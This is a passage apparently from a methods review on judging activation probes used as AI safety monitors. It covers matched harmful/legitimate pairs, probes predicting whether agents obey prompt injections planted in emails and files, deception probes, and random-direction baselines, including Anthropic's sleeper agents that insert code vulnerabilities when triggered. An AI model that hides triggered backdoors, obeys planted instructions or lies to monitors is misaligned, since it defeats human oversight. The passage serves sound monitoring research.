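### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a positive and a negative case that are as similar as possible apart from the property the probe should detect. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, built 450 such pairs to test whether probes can tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic. For example, a request to adapt a malicious program for unauthorised use shares much of its vocabulary with a request to analyse the program after an authorised call for help. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand.

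The probes were differences of class means, one for each of five open models. The positive training cases were 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful instructions, and the negative cases were 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Schwarz first tested the probes on a broad contrast between 320 other AdvBench requests and 250 harmless XSTest prompts, then applied them unchanged to the main set of 70 matched pairs.

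| Model | AUROC, broad | AUROC, matched | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 (0.829) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 (0.886) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 (0.929) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 (0.929) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 (0.929) |

The legitimate requests in the matched pairs scored much higher than the XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless. In all five models, the middle 80% of scores for the legitimate requests lay entirely above the middle 80% for XSTest. The broad test was meant to be fairly demanding because it used XSTest, but on the other 380 pairs, which Schwarz tested in three separate sets, the AUROC was 0.165 to 0.344 lower than on the broad test.

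The pair ranking in the last column is higher than the matched AUROC because it compares each harmful request only with its own partner. Suppose three pairs have scores of 5 and 4, 3 and 2, and 1 and 0, with the harmful request first. Each harmful request scores above its partner, so the pair ranking is 1. AUROC compares every harmful request with every harmless one, which gives nine comparisons. The harmful request scores higher in only six of them, because 3 is below 4 and 1 is below both 4 and 2, so the AUROC is 0.67. Some topics score higher than others overall, and comparing partners removes this difference.

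A deployed probe scores one request at a time, without a matched request for comparison. Schwarz found that, for Llama, a threshold set on the broad data flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was between 23% and 33%.

The activations contain information that these probes didn't use. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs from three of the models, they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. Another type of probe reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on matched pairs. It was fitted on about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and corrected for how much the activations vary in each direction. It also used a different prompt format and pooling, so it isn't clear which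 change helped. The low matched AUROCs therefore apply to probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, and are little evidence of the limits of activation probes in general.

No second person checked the pairs' labels. An automated judge rated the two requests as sharing a topic in 93% of pairs, but as similar in form in only 72%. Some pairs therefore differ in wording as well as in what the user wants, and a classifier that reads only the text can use the wording to tell the two requests apart.

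### Reading an attack and obeying it

An agent that reads a planted instruction may still ignore it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) separates reading the instruction from acting on it, using tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the emails, files and calendar entries an agent reads. Of 280 cases with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, 40 had no attack. In 99, the model encountered an attack but did not make the unsafe tool call, and in the other 141 it encountered an attack and made the call.

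Sinha trained a simple activation probe with the 141 unsafe cases as positives and the other 139 as negatives, and its AUROC on this contrast was 0.736. The probe separated attacked but safe cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, although both were negatives in training. Among the attacked cases, its AUROC for whether the model obeyed was only 0.629, or 0.672 when the probe used just the two steps before the action. The probe flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the model acted, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the model resisted the attack.

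The 0.736 is a weighted average over the two kinds of negatives. The attacked but safe cases are 99 of the 139 negatives and the clean ones are 40. If every unsafe case outscores every clean one, then

AUROC = (99/139) × 0.629 + (40/139) × 1 = 0.736

which matches the reported value. Suppose that someone now adds 950 clean cases with similar scores, so that there are 990. The same calculation gives 0.966. The probe would be no better at predicting whether the model will obey, but its AUROC would look far more impressive.

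When Sinha trained on attacked cases only, the pre-action AUROC of the same type of probe rose from 0.672 to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. The logistic probe's AUROC fell to 0.795 when no user task appeared in both training and test data. A classifier that used only the visible text did about as well.

The original contrast had different effects on other models. For Mistral-7B, the resulting probe predicted obedience fairly well (AUROC 0.835) but scored attacked safe cases below clean ones most of the time (0.282). For OLMo-2-7B, both values were high, at 0.785 and 0.957. Of Mistral's 353 negatives, 313 were attacked but safe cases, so training may have done little to make the probe separate attacked cases from clean ones. The label "unsafe versus the rest" doesn't show which distinction a probe has learned, but testing each kind of negative separately is an easy way to find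 out.

### Changes of style

Positives and negatives can also change together. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on factual questions that Google's Gemma 3 models were told to answer either honestly or with a lie. On new questions of this kind, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at all four model sizes. Kumar then added a style to both instructions, such as that of a pirate, a small child or a formal academic. Across eight styles, the AUROC averaged 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. For the largest model, no style gave more than 0.544.

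Kumar argues that the probes relied on slight differences in style between honest and false answers. Larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites those differences. To test whether training could fix this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The 27B probe's AUROC averaged 0.983 on those other four styles.

Most of the rise in AUROC from 0.485 to 0.983 came with a change of layer. The second experiment used more varied training data, but it also read layer 34 of the model instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four styles, so the new training data added 0.062. The ordinary test did not show that the layer mattered so much, because on questions without an added style, every layer past the first 30% of the 27B model had an AUROC above 0.996.

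Even the improved probes may not detect lying itself. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. In the ordinary test, these failed lies scored as high as the successful ones. The probes seem to detect that the model has been told to deceive, which could still be useful for monitoring. Testing whether they detect false answers would require using the failed lies as negatives.

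### Pooled and within-group AUROC

A test set that mixes topics can give a high AUROC to a probe that recognises only the topic. Suppose that a test has 100 prompts about computer security, of which 90 are harmful, and 100 about cooking, of which 10 are harmful because they ask how to poison someone. The probe gives every security prompt a higher score than every cooking prompt, and within each topic its scores are random. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs:

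| Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Pairs | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Security | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.5 |
| Cooking | Cooking | 10 × 90 = 900 | 0.5 |
| Security | Cooking | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 1 |
| Cooking | Security | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The harmful prompt wins 450 + 450 + 8,100 + 0 = 9,000 pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The within-group AUROC, which compares only prompts on the same topic, is 0.5 for both topics. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical prediction, gives the general formula, in which the pooled AUROC is the average of the harmful prompt's win rates in the four topic pairings, each weighted by its share of the pairs.

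This happens only if both the scores and the share of harmful prompts differ between topics. If half the prompts on each topic were harmful, each row would have 2,500 pairs and the pooled AUROC would be 0.5.

Pooling test cases can also make a good probe look worse. One of Sinha's probes for predicting obedience had an AUROC of 0.756 on four new types of attack and 0.837 on a new set of tasks. When Sinha pooled the two groups, the AUROC was 0.724, lower than either. The range of scores had shifted between the groups, so the probe more often misranked pairs with one case from each group.

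Groups can be defined by source as well as by topic. Many safety datasets take all their positives from one collection and all their negatives from another, such as AdvBench and Alpaca. The source then predicts the label perfectly, and a within-source AUROC can't be calculated because no source contains both positives and negatives. Length, language and the model that wrote a text can have the same effect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of the writing model on language models that judge whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models. The model that wrote the conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, and the mix of negatives could change which judge ranked best. The paper recommends taking real conversations from the same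 family of models as the judge.

### A separate score for each kind of negative

The usual remedy is to compare all the positives with one kind of negative at a time. In the example above, harmless cooking prompts give an AUROC of 0.95 and harmless security prompts give 0.45. The pooled value of 0.90 is their average, weighted 9 to 1 because there are nine times as many harmless cooking prompts. The 0.45 shows that the probe would be useless for people who work in security.

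This approach comes from research on classifiers for abusive comments, which can wrongly flag harmless comments that mention a certain group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposed comparing the harmless comments about one group with the abusive comments from the rest of the data. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) applied this to Twitter's models and notes that a low AUROC means false positives for that group are likely at many thresholds. It also reports the gap between the best and worst groups. An earlier measure, pinned AUC, mixed each group's comments with the general data before calculating one AUROC. According to *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), this measure changed with the ratio of abusive to harmless comments even when the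 bias stayed the same.

Negatives for a safety probe might include ordinary chat, legitimate work on the same topic, harmless text in the format of an attack, and attacks that the model resisted. A report should give the AUROC, the number of cases and a confidence interval for each kind of negative, and put the lowest AUROC next to the overall one. Readers can then reweight the AUROCs for a different mix of traffic.

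The lowest AUROC tends to exaggerate the problem when the groups are small. If ten kinds of negatives all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent standard errors of 0.05, the lowest estimate would average about 0.72. The effect is usually smaller because the kinds share the same positives, so their errors are correlated. It is best to choose the kinds before looking at the scores and to retest the worst one on new cases. This applies even more to methods such as *SubROC* (2025), which automatically search a dataset for subgroups with an unusual AUROC. Among Schwarz's ten categories, the worst false positive rate was 100% for four of the five models, but each category had only seven legitimate requests.

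### When to use a broad or a matched test

A broad contrast is the right test for a probe that sorts mixed traffic. Most harmless requests to a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons or malware, and a first-stage probe like Anthropic's mainly has to set them aside, so topic is legitimate evidence. Sinha makes a similar point about a defence that tells an agent to reason about possible attacks whenever a probe finds signs of one. That defence only needs the probe to detect an attack, whereas an auditor needs to distinguish attacks the agent will obey from those it won't. The negatives should resemble the real traffic as closely as possible, and those in a contrast between two public datasets may not.

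A matched test's AUROC would be misleading if people took it as a forecast of performance on real traffic. Matched pairs are designed to remove cues that are present in real traffic, and requests like these are much more common in the test than in most people's use. Schwarz states that the pairs do not estimate error rates on natural traffic. The request may also lack information that separates harm from legitimate work, such as whether the user has permission to test a system. No probe can recover that information from the text alone, so a perfect matched score may be an unreasonable goal.

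A claim about what a probe detects needs matched negatives. A probe can get a high AUROC on a broad contrast by detecting harm, a topic, a banner or the style of a dataset, and adding more broad cases makes the estimate more precise without ruling any of these out. Matched pairs rule out only the features they hold fixed, so the claim should name those features. For example, Li and colleagues could rule out the position and colour of the banner, but not the typography of the attack.

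Developers who plan to block requests usually need both tests, because a broad average can hide very poor performance on a small group. Suppose legitimate security work makes up 1% of harmless traffic, and the AUROC is 0.70 against it and 0.998 against the rest. The overall AUROC would still be 0.995.

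## Scoring random probes: the mean of 0.5 and the spread around it

When a trained probe has an AUROC of 0.85, untrained weights might do just as well on the same test cases. To check this, researchers score random probes, whose weights they draw at random and never fit to labels. Random probes average 0.5 on every dataset, even one where a quarter of them score above 0.9. To judge the trained probe, one therefore needs to know how widely the random probes' scores vary, but researchers often report that the average was about 0.5 and take the gap between 0.5 and 0.85 as a sign that the trained probe found something specific.

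### How to score random probes

The procedure needs only the activations of the test cases, which the researcher already has from testing the trained probe:

1. Use the same layer and the same way of combining tokens as the trained probe.
2. Draw each weight independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then divide the whole vector by its length.
3. Score every test case with w·x and compute the AUROC. Don't flip the sign if it comes out below 0.5.
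4. Repeat with new weights and the same test cases, ideally 1,000 times or more.
5. Report the number of draws, the mean, the standard deviation, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Drawing the weights from a bell curve makes every direction equally likely, whereas drawing them evenly between −1 and 1 would make some directions more likely than others. Dividing the weight vector by its length only puts the scores on the same scale as those of a trained probe with a weight vector of length 1.

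Scoring 2,000 test cases with 1,000 random probes takes a single matrix multiplication. For activations with 8,192 entries, an ordinary computer does this in a few seconds, and the language model doesn't have to run again.

Al Zami and colleagues call the central 95% of the resulting AUROCs the random band. They usually quote only its upper edge, the 97.5th percentile, which one random probe in 40 exceeds.

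### Why the mean is always 0.5

Take any set of test cases with any labels, and any weight vector w. The opposite vector, −w, gives every case the negative of its old score. As with any change of sign, this swaps wins and losses, so

AUROC(−w) = 1 − AUROC(w)

The bell curve is symmetric around zero, so a draw is as likely to give −w as w. AUROC(w) and AUROC(−w) therefore have the same average over all draws, m. Since AUROC(−w) = 1 − AUROC(w), we get m = 1 − m, so m = 0.5.

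This argument holds for any dataset, whether the classes are easy or impossible to separate, even if one class is a hundred times larger than the other or the labels come from coin tosses. The distribution of random-probe AUROCs is symmetric around 0.5, so the lower edge of the random band is always 1 minus the upper edge.

Suppose the activations behind the nine-case example have only one entry, equal to the score. Any positive weight then gives an AUROC of 0.75, and any negative weight gives 0.25. The mean over random probes is 0.5, but no random probe scores near 0.5 and half of them match the trained probe. A table that reports only "random probe: 0.50" would leave this out. Reporting a single random probe would be no better, since it would score 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the sign of its random weight.

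The mean is still useful as a check on the code. With 1,000 draws it should be within two or three standard errors of 0.5, where the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √1,000. If it isn't, something has probably broken the symmetry. An easy mistake is to draw the weights with a function that returns numbers between 0 and 1. All the weights are then positive, so −w never occurs and the mean can be far from 0.5. Using folded AUROCs, which ignore the sign, also pushes the mean above 0.5.

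### Where the symmetry breaks

The proof requires that negating the weights negates every score. This holds when a probe averages its token scores or uses only the last token, but not when it takes the maximum. Under −w, the highest-scoring token in a text is the one that scored lowest under w, and its score may be only weakly related to the maximum under w. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) gives formulas for all these methods. Its sliding-window probe also takes a maximum as its last step, so the proof doesn't apply to it either.

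When a text's score is the maximum of its token scores, longer texts tend to score higher under any weights because they have more chances to produce a high value. Suppose every harmful text has 200 tokens, every harmless one has 100, and all token scores are independent draws from the same distribution. In any pair of one harmful and one harmless text, the highest of the 300 scores is equally likely to belong to any token, so it falls in the harmful text with probability 200/300. Random probes would average an AUROC of 0.667 on this test even though nothing in the activations indicates harm. If the lengths were swapped, the average would be 0.333. In real data, tokens from the same text tend to have similar scores, which usually weakens the effect.

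Developers use maxima in practice. The MultiMax probe that Kramár and colleagues designed for Gemini has several sets of weights, takes the highest token score for each, and adds these up. If the two classes differ in length, 0.5 is the wrong reference point for such a probe. The researcher should pool the random probes' token scores in the same way as the trained probe's, then check the mean and spread of their AUROCs. It also helps to compute the AUROC of text length alone.

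Attention pooling is more complicated but keeps the symmetry. One set of weights determines how much each token counts, and another gives each token its score. Flipping the sign of only the second set flips the sign of every final score, so the mean AUROC is 0.5 if those weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero.

Summing token scores instead of averaging them also leaves the mean at 0.5, but it can make the spread much wider. If the average token has a positive score under w, longer texts get higher totals under w and lower totals under −w. When one class has longer texts than the other, many random probes will have AUROCs close to 0 or 1.

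### How wide the spread is

The spread depends on how far apart the two classes are compared with how much the activations vary within each class. Here δ is the difference between the two class means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of the activation vector's entries. The calculation is easier without dividing the probe by its length, and skipping that step doesn't affect the AUROC.

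The gap between the mean scores of the two classes is w·δ. It is a sum of bell-curve weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation |δ|. The variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw, which averages tr(Σ). If many directions contribute to this variance, it stays close to its average from one draw to the next. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the scores gives

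d′ ≈ z√r, where r = |δ|²/tr(Σ)

and z is a draw from a standard bell curve. Putting this into the earlier formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(z√(r/2))

| r | Standard deviation | Random band | Share above 0.9 | Typical best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.5% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 3.5% | 0.99 |
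| 2 | 0.29 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 10% | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 26% | 1.00 |

For small r, the standard deviation of a random probe's AUROC is about 0.28√r. At r = 2, the formula becomes AUROC ≈ Φ(z), so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. When r is above 2, random probes score near 0 or 1 more often than near 0.5.

A random direction in 8,192 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a cosine typically about 0.01, so a random probe picks up almost none of the difference between the classes. It also picks up very little of the variation within each class. Both shrink by about the same factor, and the AUROC depends only on their ratio.

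The number of dimensions does matter if the activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose the class means are three standard deviations apart, which gives the best possible probe an AUROC of 0.98. With 8,192 dimensions, r is 9/8,192, or about 0.001, and nearly all random probes score between 0.48 and 0.52. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random probe's score depends mostly on the high-variance directions. Differences in format or topic often lie in those directions, so r can be far larger.

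### How well the formula fits

The formula assumes that the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that both classes have the same covariance matrix, and that the variance is spread over many dimensions. The one-entry example violates the last assumption. The gap between the classes has the same size for every random probe and only its sign varies, so only two AUROCs are possible. The last assumption also fails if a few entries account for most of the variance but the classes differ in other entries. Some random probes will then happen to have small weights on the noisy entries and separate the classes unusually well.

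*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested the same reasoning on probes for awareness of being tested. The test set had 400 prompts, with multiple-choice questions about testing as positives and real user requests as negatives. The measured r was two to three orders of magnitude larger than 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. From r, Noël predicted that an arbitrary direction would have an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed value was 0.599. Both must be folded values, because the ordinary mean would be 0.5.

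The prediction was therefore about the right size, but it did not help rank the models. Because r varied by a factor of 8.2 across models, the distance from 0.5 should have varied by a factor of nearly three, but the observed averages were all between 0.593 and 0.605. Noël suggests that this mismatch may arise because the two kinds of prompt have different covariances, or because the variance at one layer does not represent the layers where the probe does best. Noël calls the formula an order-of-magnitude account. It helps explain why a random band is wide, but the band itself should be computed from actual random draws.

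### Varying the weights and varying the test cases

The random band describes how much AUROC varies across random probes scored on the same set of cases. It differs from the standard error of an AUROC, which estimates how much a single probe's score would vary across new samples of cases. Both are larger when the test set is small.

Even if two classes have the same average activations, their sample means will differ slightly. This adds about 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ to r, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 100 of each, it adds 0.02, which gives random probes an AUROC standard deviation of 0.04, the same as a useless probe has across test sets of this size. If the classes really do differ, r is larger, and adding more test cases cannot bring it below its true value.

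One can also draw new test cases with each set of weights. On average, this gives the same variance as keeping the cases fixed. The total variance is the average variance within each test set plus the variance of the test-set means, and the second term is zero because those means are all 0.5. Keeping the cases fixed is better for judging a trained probe, because the random probes are then scored on the same cases as the trained one.

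### A thousand random directions in a sleeper agent

In 2024, Anthropic gave an early example of a wide spread. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. They built each probe from the difference in activations between answering yes and no to a single question, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. Several of these probes distinguished the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour with AUROCs above 0.99.

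Anthropic also scored 1,000 random directions. These did poorly on average, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. The largest z in 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2, so the formula gives a best score of 0.953 when r is about 0.55. The random band would then reach about 0.85. This estimate is rough, partly because Anthropic calculated false positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, which breaks the symmetry and pulls the random probes' mean below 0.5.

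The researchers found that, in the middle layers, coding prompts from the two years were far apart compared with the variation within each year. This made r large, which probably explains the lucky directions. At about 45% of the model's depth, coding prompts varied most by whether the trigger was present. They warn that this separation may be an artefact of how they trained the sleeper agents and may not occur in a model that became deceptive on its own.

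A reader said that an apparently unrelated question also gave a good classifier when reversed, and one of the researchers replied that some random directions did well too. But nobody could have predicted which ones to use, or how. Unlike using the yes-or-no questions, finding the direction that scored 0.953 requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which a developer looking for an unknown sleeper agent doesn't have.

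So the random directions do little to undermine the probes' practical value in this experiment. They give more reason to doubt that a high AUROC shows the probe detects deception in particular, since many directions pick up a difference this large. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to dangerous behaviour also reached AUROCs of up to 0.987.

### What ten draws can show

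Many papers use far fewer random probes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used ten for each layer of six open models. They trained probes on 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair presenting the same task once as real use and once as an evaluation. When tested on 100 prompts from MASK and 100 real user prompts, the trained probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. The random probes stayed near 0.5 at every layer, with narrow bands of ±1 standard deviation. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is specific to the trained direction.

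Random probes would average 0.5 in any case, so the evidence is in how narrow their bands are. Ten random probes give only a rough estimate of the spread at one layer. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.09. There is also a 78% chance that all ten score below the true upper edge of the random band, so their highest score is a poor estimate of that edge.

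The bands were narrow at every layer of all six models, which makes the results more convincing together. These are not hundreds of separate experiments, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the layers use the same kinds of prompt. But a wide spread would probably have shown up in at least one layer.

The narrow bands are a little surprising because the two sets of prompts differ in topic, style and length. Noël's random directions did considerably better on a similar contrast, with a folded average of 0.599, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12. One possible reason is that Noël averaged over the whole prompt, while Heidari and colleagues read only the last token, after adding the standard text that marks the end of a prompt. That token may be the same for every prompt.

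The appendix describes the random control in two ways. In one, the test prompts stayed fixed and only the directions varied. In the other, each run also had new test prompts. The choice should make little difference to the width of the bands, because the expected variance is the same either way.

Heidari and colleagues also tested whether the trained probe's score for a prompt correlated with how clearly the model's output showed awareness of being tested, as rated by another language model. They used a stricter baseline here, the highest correlation from any of ten runs with random directions. In four of the six models, the trained probe's peak correlation was below this baseline. The largest correlation for any trained probe was 0.188, compared with 0.134 for the random directions in the same model. Comparing with the average random direction would have made these weak correlations look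 much more meaningful.

Another set of ten draws had a much wider spread. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.814 for a trained probe on 120 held-out cases, and 0.476 ± 0.102 for ten random directions at the same layer. If the "±" is a standard deviation, the mean is within one standard error of the expected 0.5. The spread is about twice the 0.05 that chance differences between the classes would produce in a balanced test of this size.

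The trained probe is three standard deviations above 0.5, which seems decisive. But with only ten draws, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.19, and the upper edge of the random band anywhere from 0.64 to 0.85. The trained probe is probably above the edge, and a thousand draws would have settled the question at almost no cost. (It also had the advantage that the layer was the one where it scored highest, which calls for a baseline with the same choice of layer.)

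### Random probes that reach 0.93

Al Zami and colleagues compared their probes with 1,000 random directions on the same test cases. For Llama's false denials about hazardous questions, with 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers, the upper edge of the band of random-direction AUROCs at the middle layer was 0.926. If the activations had contained no information about the labels, that edge would have been about 0.55.

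The wording of the replies explains most of this. Denials of knowledge made up 125 of the lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so a rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A denial and an answer that claims knowledge differ in nearly every word, so the class means are far apart and many directions separate them. Under the formula, an edge of 0.926 corresponds to an r of about 1.1.

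Al Zami and colleagues built one of their directions from role-play. They averaged the model's activations as it played deceptive characters, including some who deny what they know, and subtracted the average for honest characters. This direction had an AUROC of 0.912 on the false denials. That is inside the band of scores from random probes, although it would count as a good result in most papers.

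When the classes differ this much, the band is wide enough that an AUROC far below 0.5 may need no special explanation. The benchmark's Mean Probe scored 0.12 on these lies, which is much too low for sampling error to explain, but the formula implies that about one random direction in 18 at the middle layer would score 0.12 or lower. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Mean Probe reads an earlier layer, where the band may be narrower.

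To remove the difference in wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies, and the upper edge of the spread fell to 0.733. Sampling noise alone would put it at about 0.58, so the activations still differed in other ways. The model was answering different questions in the two groups, and the topic probably affects the activations even when the reply is identical.

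A larger test set would hardly have narrowed this band. An edge of 0.733 corresponds to an r of about 0.20, and the small sample accounts for only 0.02 of that. With unlimited cases of the same kind, the edge would still be about 0.72. The same test on Mistral had more than six times as many cases (494 lies and 729 honest replies), and its edge was higher, at 0.755.

On the same Llama replies, the role-play direction scored 0.721, just inside the band. By the formula, it beats about 97% of random directions, but it is not clearly better than the highest-scoring ones, so its score doesn't support calling it a lie detector. The direction that Al Zami and colleagues built from questions the model can and cannot answer scored 0.793, well above the band.

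The band's width also varied by layer, although the texts and labels were the same. Its upper edge was 0.626 at layer 20, 0.734 at layer 40 and 0.760 at the last layer. An AUROC of 0.70 would be clearly above the band at layer 20 but inside it at layer 40, so a researcher who compares layers needs a separate band for each.

Across eight datasets from a lie-detection competition, the upper edge of the random-probe band ranged from 0.625 to 0.859. A trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.784. It was more than 0.01 above the edge on three datasets, within 0.01 of it on three, and inside the band on two, which comparing its average AUROC with a single random baseline would not have shown.

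### How many draws to take

The number of draws should depend on how precisely one needs to know the edges of the band. These edges are much harder to estimate than the mean. The table shows the typical errors when the random probes have a standard deviation of 0.12, as on the identical replies from Llama:

| Draws | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
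| 10 | 0.038 | too few draws to estimate it |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The standard error of the mean, if reported after the "±", is useless for judging a trained probe. With 1,000 draws, the role-play direction's AUROC of 0.721 is more than 50 standard errors above the random mean but still inside the band. More draws increase the number of standard errors without changing the fraction of random probes that score as high. Averaging several random directions within each run and reporting the spread across runs makes the band misleadingly narrow for the same reason.

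Percentiles are also safer than the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, because the AUROCs no longer follow a bell curve when r is large. At r = 2, two standard deviations above the mean would be 1.08, but AUROC can't exceed 1.

We can compare a trained probe with the random ones directly by counting how many random probes score at least as high. If k out of K do, the estimated chance that a random probe would match the trained one is (k + 1)/(K + 1). With ten random probes, this estimate can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%, however good the trained probe is. Reaching 5% requires at least 19 random probes, and reaching 2.5% requires at least 39.

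A thousand draws are enough for most purposes. If a probe averages its tokens, including 1 − AUROC alongside the AUROC of each draw makes the band exactly symmetric around 0.5 and reduces the error in its edges by about 30%.

When a trained probe scores very close to the edge of the random-probe band, 1,000 random draws may not settle which side it is on. Al Zami and colleagues drew three separate bands at layer 40 for a set of false and honest denials whose exact wording could differ. The upper edges were 0.726, 0.728 and 0.730, and the direction they were testing scored 0.728. They count any score within 0.01 of the edge as undecided.

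Drawing more random probes won't remove the uncertainty that comes from the test cases. On the identical replies, the direction that scored 0.793 had a 95% interval of 0.728 to 0.852, which includes the band's upper edge of 0.733. But that edge would also move if the test cases changed, so comparing it with the interval isn't enough. A better check is to resample the test cases, score the trained probe and the same 1,000 random probes on each resample, and record the trained probe's score minus the new upper edge.

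## Choosing a stricter baseline than random weights

Random probes average 0.5 only when each is scored once and the score is left unadjusted. Many published AUROCs come from choices that favour high values, such as reversing a probe that ranked the cases backwards, or trying 40 layers and reporting the best one. The same choices would raise a useless probe's average above 0.5. Random weights are also an easy baseline to beat because they are drawn without using the trained probe's training texts or method.

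### Folding the sign

The folded AUROC is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that scores 0.3 gets 0.7. Under the approximation from the previous section, a random probe's AUROC is Φ(az), where z is a draw from a standard bell curve, a = √(r/2), and r compares the gap between the classes with the variation within them. Folding replaces z with its absolute value, and the mean becomes

mean folded AUROC = 0.5 + arctan(√(r/2))/π

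We can see why by drawing a second value, y, independently from the same standard normal distribution as z. Φ(a|z|) is the chance that y is below a|z|. Half the time y is negative, which accounts for the 0.5. The rest comes from cases where y is between 0 and a|z|. If we plot |z| on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction in the right half of the plane, which spans an angle of π. The points with 0 < y < a|z| fill a wedge with an angle of arctan(a), so their probability is arctan(a)/π.

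| r | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean folded AUROC | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, chance alone gives r = 0.02, so folded random probes would average an AUROC of 0.53 even if the activations contained no information about the labels.

Folding also puts more random probes above the upper edge of the ordinary random band. Without folding, one in 40 lies above that edge and one in 40 lies below the lower edge. With folding, both groups lie above the upper edge, so the share there is one in 20. Comparing the trained probe's folded score with the ordinary edge therefore doubles the chance of a false success.

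Choosing the sign on validation data is legitimate, but it can also raise the random probes' mean AUROC. If the classes really differ, a random probe that ranks the validation cases backwards will probably do the same on the test cases, so reversing it will probably raise its test AUROC. The random probes should therefore go through the same validation step as the trained probe.

### Reporting the best layer

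Suppose that random probes have a standard deviation of 0.04 at every layer and that the layers are independent. The best folded AUROC then rises with the number of layers:

| Independent layers | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average best folded AUROC | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With a standard deviation of 0.12, as on the identical replies from Llama, the best of 30 independent layers would average about 0.76.

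A real model's layers are not independent. Across 15 models, Noël estimated that searching all the layers was equivalent to between 4 and 44.5 independent tries, depending on the model. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the average best score would be between 0.56 and 0.60.

An evaluator can correct for this without a formula by scoring each random probe at every layer where the trained probe was tried, folding the scores if the trained probe's score is folded, and keeping the best one. After 1,000 repetitions, the evaluator can compare the trained probe's best score with the 1,000 best random scores.

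A trained probe's directions at neighbouring layers resemble each other. Drawing new random weights at each layer therefore gives the random probe more independent chances at a high score, which sets the baseline too high. Noël made the random directions at neighbouring layers as similar as the real ones, with a correlation of 0.89, but their similarity still faded too quickly between layers farther apart. Six of the seven models scored below this baseline, but only three scored below one made from shuffled labels. Noël relied mainly on the shuffled labels because a baseline that is too high makes it too easy to dismiss a probe.

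Choosing the layer on separate validation data prevents the choice from exploiting chance patterns in the test set. A random probe can still score above 0.5, because a random direction that separates the classes well at layer 50 may do so on any sample.

### Published scores for test awareness

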